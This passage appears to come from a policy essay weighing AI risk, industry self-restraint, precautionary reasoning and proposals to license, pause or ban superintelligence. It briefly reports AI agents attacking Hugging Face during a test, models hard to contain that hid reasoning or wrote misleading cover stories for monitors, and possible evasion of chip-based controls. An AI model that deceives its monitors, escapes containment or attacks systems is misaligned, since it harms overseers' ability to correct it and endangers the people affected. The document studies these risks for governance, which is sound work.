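In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

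Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. But by its own account, no careless rival had yet forced it to give up the promise, so it did so in anticipation of competitive pressure. This is strong evidence for premise 5 because it comes from a company that had made caution part of its identity.

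### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

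They ask only that the US government support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The request does not call for anyone to slow down now.

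By September the statement had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 first-day signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list kept by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

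The signatories differ on how urgent this is. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

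### Staff who fear their own models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think better methods will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

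Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited training delays it had accepted on a recent model in order to improve security.

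The sources are anonymous and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree, so the article is better evidence of a serious dispute than of uncontrollable models. Withholding a model from customers also does little to reduce the competition, because the company can still use it to build the next model.

### How far the companies hold back

Developers do show some restraint. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack. In November Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, and it has delayed one large training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of Anthropic's two measures using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation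 of nearly all office work by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay. Lifland wants an immediate pause, and the figures depend on a speculative model, but they suggest that this much restraint changes little.

Amodei (2026) accepts much of premise 5 in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that companies must slow the improvement of their models and that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation but still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

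Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company with good practices attracts better staff and its rivals copy it. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, spreading them does not make up for the faster race.

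Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should police itself. A slowdown could protect whichever company was ahead. But Karpf's objection concerns who should set the pace, and it strengthens the claim that companies won't hold back on their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A law that ended the race could sacrifice some of these benefits.

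So far the American government has mostly left restraint to the companies. In September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

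Premise 5 is therefore well supported, with one qualification. Companies will make small sacrifices alone, and many of their leaders say they would make larger ones together. This supports a common rule that everyone can verify, but does not by itself favour a prohibition over a milder rule.

### Three forms of the precautionary principle

Premise 6 concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The usual argument for acting early is the precautionary principle, which comes in several forms:

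- Weak: uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- Strong: whoever wants to do something risky must show that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998.
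- Catastrophic: governments should give special weight to the worst outcomes, even when these are unlikely or nobody can say how likely they are. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a version of this.

Hardly anyone rejects the weak form of the precautionary principle, and it is enough to rebut the claim that governments must wait for proof. But it permits only cost-effective measures, which could mean either compulsory testing or a ban. Strict controls forbid development by default, so justifying them requires something closer to the strong form.

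Supporters of strict controls say the burden of proof should shift to developers because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A government can later lift an unnecessary halt on AI, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974, using the example of developing a wilderness. They argued that when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the other choice open has value even for someone who isn't especially afraid of risk.

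The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when Anthropic tested whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Companies could sell models like these if regulators had to prove danger, but not if developers had to prove safety. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put the burden on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, ideally to an outside body that decides whether the argument is good enough.

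### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal, which also kills. A regulator that delays a drug until its safety is certain leaves patients to die of the disease. He argued that the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid building systems that might escape control, but it would also forbid a halt, which might cost lives by delaying new medicines or leave people without help against the next pandemic.

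This objection is decisive against the strong form as a general rule, but weaker against the catastrophic form, under which governments compare the worst outcomes rather than try to eliminate every risk. A common version, the maximin rule, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of waiting is several more decades of ordinary disease, maximin favours waiting. But if waiting also carries some risk of extinction, for instance from an engineered virus that better AI could have stopped, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin favours neither option.

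The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin makes sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes from the risky option that are realistic possibilities. The last condition prevents people from invoking the rule against any disaster they can imagine. For AI, the condition about gains is the most doubtful, because the cautious option guarantees only that people will keep dying at roughly today's rate, and they may care a great deal about improving on that.

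### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost anything. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger asks for the philosopher Blaise Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal shouldn't hand over his wallet, perhaps governments shouldn't reorganise an industry to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe.

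Supporters of strict controls reply that the probability isn't tiny. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far higher than the risks that people insure their houses against. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts an estimate that large, but the benefit of a law also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A 5% risk might fall by only one part in a million if a small country banned training runs that nobody planned to do there.

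### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the best-known large survey of expert opinion on the danger. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The median respondent put a 5% probability on future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The averages were higher, from about 14% to 19% depending on the question, because some respondents gave very high numbers.

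The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the catastrophe would result from people's inability to control AI. But a disaster with one particular AI-related cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any AI-related cause. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with well-founded estimates should not produce this pattern. The more vivid description may have made the danger easier to imagine.

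Other experts give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had also given AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win gold by then, so a good general record did not make them reliable about AI.

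Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the laws of motion. Forecasters of an AI takeover have no past cases or tested theory to use, so they rely on judgement alone. Also, only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and they did so before the agents and incidents of 2026. The survey is good evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but poor evidence that the probability is 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%.

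### The cost of delay

A calculation can still show which assumptions matter. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. If a ten-year delay would postpone medicine that would save 2 million people a year, 20 million people would die because of the delay.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to later medicine | Net result |
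|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 80 million | 20 million | 60 million saved |
| One twentieth | 20 million | 20 million | Break-even |
| One hundredth | 4 million | 20 million | 16 million lost |

The result also depends on the estimated risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, expected deaths fall to about 30 million, and even a delay that removed a fifth of the risk would save only 6 million lives. The table also counts every life equally. If medicine gave each patient 10 more years and each person lost 40 to extinction, the totals in the bottom row would be much closer, at 160 million years of life saved and 200 million lost.

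No one has measured how much of the risk a delay would remove, and that would depend on how people used the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He now expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from current models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a short delay would do little to improve safety, and a longer one would cause more deaths.

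Halting work on more powerful models could also lead to far more than 2 million deaths a year. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But scientists could still use existing models during a halt, which would reduce the number of deaths.

### Jones's growth model

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

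*g* / *δ* > *v*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Studies of what people will pay to avoid danger suggest that *v* is about 6 in the United States today. With a growth rate of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, the left-hand side is 10, so people should start using AI. With an annual risk of 2% it is 5, so they never should.

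As people become richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. They should stop when it reaches 10, and the date depends heavily on how quickly money loses its value to them:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years. They would be about 55 times richer, but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction.
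- If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

On the more cautious assumption, even unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, which would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven. Longer life would justify a larger risk, because extra years do not lose value as extra dollars do and can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. Jones found that if AI halved the death rate, even quite cautious people might accept a one-off risk of roughly a quarter. The case against delay therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

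### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom developed the medical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. He supposes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, which would give them about 1,400 years. On those figures, building superintelligence would increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%.

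That figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. A delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the system safer. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the 20 million in the table becomes 600 million, which is more than the 400 million expected deaths from the entire risk. A ten-year delay would then be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe.

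A higher initial risk makes waiting more attractive. At 5%, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to justify the deaths that occur during it. At 50%, about 0.4 points is enough, because the AI would otherwise have killed half of the people who die during the delay. There is also much more risk to remove. In Bostrom's models, long delays are best when the danger is large and safety research is making steady progress, while short delays or none are best when the danger is small or research is achieving little. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers can then study the actual system. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

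The argument depends on very large medical benefits reaching nearly everyone. A superintelligence that cured some cancers but did not stop ageing would justify far less risk. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient chooses to have an operation, while a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of billions of people, many of whom might refuse it.

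### Counting future generations

Earlier medicine cannot save people who have not yet been born, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Suppose 800 billion people, a hundred times today's population, would live in the future if humanity survived. A delay that removed a hundredth of a 5% extinction risk would then preserve 400 million expected future lives, compared with the 20 million lives lost because medicine came later. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) went further, arguing that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

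Bostrom's two papers differ mainly in whose interests they count. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. On that view, the decision whether to delay should depend on the lives of people who could still be saved. Those who count future people equally have a much stronger argument for delay, but they face the problem of Pascal's mugging again. If the future might contain trillions of trillions of people, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk would outweigh all the lives that a delay could lose, so they would need some other way to decide when a reduction is too small to act on.

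## Proposals to license, pause or prohibit

Governments already make drug companies show that a product is safe before they sell it, and licensing would place the same duty on AI developers. A pause or prohibition would go further, because a company could not get an exemption by producing good evidence that its own system is safe.

### Licensing, as with new drugs

In the United States, a company with a promising drug tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration to try it on people. Trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results and may not sell the drug until the agency accepts that it is safe and effective for a stated use, so inconclusive evidence keeps the drug off the market.

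In September 2026, Aguirre called for two AI licences, one before development and one before release. Under such a law, a developer might have to submit its plans for security and testing before it trained a model above a set size, and its test results before it sold the model. The first licence matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on an internal research model, so requiring a licence only for release would not have prevented the attack.

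AI is harder to license than medicine. A model might behave well in a trial because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Regulators also approve a drug for a stated use, whereas customers use a general model in ways that nobody has listed, and the developer would need to show that it was safe in all of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rejects licensing because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But a regulator can refuse a licence without knowing how to make a system safe. If no developer could meet the standard, licensing would act as a prohibition until somebody produced good enough evidence of safety. The greater risk is that a regulator under commercial and political pressure would accept weak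 evidence.

### Aguirre's limits on combined abilities

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy, but it only drives. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, but it does nothing else. Society could keep tools like these and still refuse to build a system that is strong in all three.

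Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay (2025) distinguishes development that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from development that they must manage, such as the general systems already in use. A prohibition needs precise definitions and practical enforcement, and it must be international because a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Managing general systems involves more ambiguous cases, so it depends on strong institutions.

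Much of the enforcement would come from the chips. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software. Similar features in AI chips could let an authority do four things:

- Location: a chip could work differently, or not at all, depending on where it was.
- Connections: a chip could link only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
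- Metering: a chip could carry out a licensed amount of computation and then stop until it received a new permission.
- Speed: a chip could refuse to run a model faster than a set rate.

With a metered licence that lasts an hour, a model stops within the hour unless somebody renews it, whereas normally somebody has to notice a problem and act in time to shut the model down. An agent would therefore gain little by disabling an off switch, though it would have a reason to steal the means of issuing permissions or to deceive the person who issues them. Scher and colleagues think that if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, owners could probably defeat such remote controls, for example by not installing updates.

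The limit on combined abilities also has a weakness. Intelligence and generality come mainly from expensive training, but a customer can add autonomy in an afternoon by connecting a model to tools. A regulator would have to either police software that almost anyone can write or treat every capable general model as already autonomous. The second approach is easier to enforce but would bring ordinary chatbots under the strictest rules. Aguirre's proposal is an essay rather than draft legislation, so no legislature has had to choose between the two approaches.

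### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI and, after the pause, introduce a form of licensing. According to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

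Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill, give two definitions of superintelligence. A system that meets either one is illegal:

1. Its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of areas or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to reach that level.
2. It is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

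A new cabinet-level department, with an advisory board of experts, would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

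The pause would end once the department was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would have no fixed end date, so a Congress that denied the department funding could prolong it indefinitely. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

### Whether the first definition covers models on sale

The first definition does not specify which humans to compare a system with or how many areas make a broad range, so whether a system meets it depends on the comparison used.

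If the standard is an unskilled adult, the ban Sanders and Casar announced would probably cover models that were already on sale and used by millions of people. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, Lord Tarassenko used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind (Hansard, 2026). AI at level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person, and AI at level 5 outperforms everyone. Tarassenko put general AI at level 1, and models have improved since then.

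Models still fall short of skilled professionals on at least one broad test, the Remote Labor Index, where even Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects. Models do better on shorter tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that a few dozen of those make a broad range. The prosecutor could also cite the words "easily be modified", since a model that fails alone may succeed with better tools, and might be able to use the developers' own publicity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported.

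Sanders and Casar probably did not intend this result. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and the pause and the approval process would have little left to regulate if every leading model already counted as superintelligent. Still, few engineers would want to rely on that argument when they could face 20 years in prison if a court rejected it.

The wording may have changed before the bill came out. Fortune's account of the version unveiled on 23 September describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and omits the word "match". This would exempt a system that only equalled people, but it still doesn't specify which people. The sponsors' documents are also inconsistent about shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems that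 can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. The summary describes subverting shutdown as an ability that the department would help to remove. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in a test would need to know whether to repair it or destroy it.

A better definition could name a comparison group and a set of tests. Lord Hunt, who opened the Lords debate, pointed to British embryo research as proof that lawmakers can draw a line early. A committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. But intelligence has no measure as simple as a count of days. The second definition avoids the comparison with people, though no one could safely test whether a system was able to disempower humanity. "Undermining" a government is also vague enough to cover an effective propaganda tool.

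### Objections to the bill's costs and its prospects

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, objected that a ban would mean losing the benefits of better AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Sanders replied to such concerns in general terms, saying that society should not let companies make more advanced products when they admit they don't fully understand the ones they have. The press release also presents the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises, since Meta and OpenAI had both said they would stop development if they could not make a system safe.

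Castro's objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban. Lower household bills would not justify building a system that could disempower humanity, but the pause would also stop systems that people could control and that might help find new medicines. The public's loss would depend on how long the department took to write its rules.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders answered the complaint that China would carry on by saying the two countries could negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev had over nuclear weapons, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

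Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The British bill and its precursors

The British bill defines superintelligence as the power to defeat the state, without comparing it to human intelligence. A model that answered physics questions better than any professor would not count unless it also had that power.

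Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The bill's definition, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, matches the one in ControlAI's May draft almost word for word. Like the draft, the bill would create new criminal offences, restrict precursors and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The finer details below come from the May draft, and the version before Parliament may differ.

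Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so the rules on precursors would do most of the work. ControlAI divides these into three kinds:

- Resources, starting with computing power. The largest suppliers must record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, why. Every supplier must report suspected offences, much as banks report suspected money laundering.
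- Skills, such as breaking into networks without meaningful human control. Developers must take set precautions against improving these, including filtering training data and not rewarding such behaviour.
- Accelerants, starting with automated AI research, which the draft makes a crime in itself.

The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules and send in inspectors. An inspector could test a model and bar the company from watching or keeping a copy of the test, so that the company could not train its next model to pass. If one of a system's skills approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop using the system for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

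Under the draft bill, people who develop, deploy or operate superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same penalties apply to automated AI research, so the head of a London laboratory could in theory face life imprisonment for letting an agent design and run training experiments without approval at each stage. Supporters would answer that such research is the most likely route to a sudden loss of control, and that a ban on the finished system alone would come too late. The bill has no expiry date, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it.

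### How the presumption of recklessness would work

A developer could commit the main offence through recklessness, without wanting to build superintelligence. There must be a substantial risk that the work could produce superintelligence or help someone to produce it. The developer must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or have carried on when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped.

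The draft makes both parts easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk whenever the work has led to a "material" improvement in a precursor skill, meaning one an expert would consider a meaningful increase. If a developer has ignored a required precaution closely connected with the risk, a court can treat that as recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a British company with a turnover of £500 million trains a model to review code, and the model turns out to be much better than the last one at finding software flaws.

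1. The company checks whether a precursor skill has improved. Finding a flaw is not the same as using it to break in, so better code review alone might not count. But in the company's tests, the new model breaks into 9 of 20 practice networks without help, and the old one managed 2.
2. An expert would probably call this a meaningful increase, so a court would presume a substantial risk.
3. If the company had skipped the required filtering of its training data, the court could find it reckless. If it had taken every precaution, prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped, perhaps because earlier test results had given a clear warning.
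4. On conviction, the company could pay up to £50 million and would forfeit the model. The executives responsible could face life in prison. For a start-up with a turnover of £1 million, the maximum fine would still be £18 million.

A company that improves a precursor skill on purpose is in a worse position, because the draft treats such work as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Good intentions are no defence. For example, security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A firm that trained a model for this service would commit the *intentional* offence, even if it had never thought about superintelligence. The ban also binds the Crown, so government security agencies would get no automatic exemption.

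The draft contains partial answers. Before making rules on precautions, the Home Secretary must tell Parliament which dangers they address and why they restrict no more than necessary, and must review that reasoning at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. A self-reporting scheme would protect companies that took the prescribed measures but got a dangerous result by accident. The code-review company could therefore report its unexpected result and stop, but the scheme would not protect the security firm, which produced its result deliberately. Parliament could fix much of the problem by licensing defensive work, although someone would then have to decide whose work on attacks was really for defence.

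The presumption of a substantial risk also raises a question of fairness, because its clause does not mention evidence to the contrary, while the clause on ignored precautions allows for it. English courts have sometimes read such clauses narrowly to protect the presumption of innocence, and might do so here. The draft's fine for ignoring precautions also mistakenly refers to the subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review the rules.

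### The limited reach of a British ban

The law would apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the United Kingdom. A company could avoid it by moving its research abroad, though one that planned a foreign training run largely from London might still be covered. In PoliticsHome, Sobel called superintelligence an international security problem that demands an international solution, and the draft would require the government to hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year.

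The bill has drawn more support in Parliament than most similar bills. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused. It did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

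Sobel's bill will probably not become law, because it lacks government support and bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without it. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to pass it. The second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, was set for 13 November.

Even some people who take the danger seriously doubt that an international ban is feasible. In the January debate, Tarassenko concluded, after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He proposed an ethics commission and a consultation on compulsory testing instead. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would stand in the way.

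### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for an international halt comes from MIRI's technical governance team, which published it in November 2025. It proposes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would need unanimity to make decisions, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

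The main limits are on training compute. The table lists the thresholds from Scher and colleagues' report, along with a post-training threshold from MIRI's *Summary*. Post-training is the further training a model receives after its initial training on a large body of text.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
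| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle range, the agreement would work as a licensing scheme. A developer would report its code, data and expected compute, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. The technical body could pause it if the results looked alarming.

These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models. The drafters set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous.

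Clusters of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to monitored facilities. If each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, but about five years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but not the main prohibition. MIRI notes that a cluster of 16 H100s is typical of a well-funded university laboratory, so larger academic groups would come under inspection too.

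### The ban on research

A limit on compute would not last if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold.

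The agreement would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general models, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, would remain legal.

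The boundary is hard to draw. A method that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans may also help a general model learn from less text, and researchers often can't tell in advance. Safety research has the same problem, since a better way to make a model follow instructions probably also makes it more useful. The technical body could authorise special training runs for safety or medicine, but its officials would have to judge each method before anyone knew what it could do. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary, because a limit on hardware alone would eventually require governments to monitor home computers.

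They give a similar answer to the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept the risk but consider the present course worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks such a system is coming soon, but a much weaker one to someone who expects slower progress and so sees the surveillance as a certain harm and a dictatorship of so few people as a distant possibility.

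### Ending the agreement, and starting it

Under the agreement, countries would enforce the rules through their own agencies, and national law would govern the punishment of individuals. A state that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or, as a last resort, military action. Any state could withdraw on 12 months' notice.

The halt has no fixed length and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have set up a cautious, jointly monitored project to build it. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know whether it would be enough. Fundamental changes need the Council's unanimous consent, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in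 place by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met, and the other could then only comply or leave.

No government has adopted the agreement, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI proposes building up to it in stages, starting with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

Delay could make the draft agreement obsolete. In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed it was technically sufficient if governments put it into effect immediately. They meant it to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because such a system could keep finding better methods without another large training run. Governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be far more intrusive. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the recent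 acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research, so an agreement signed now might already need those controls.

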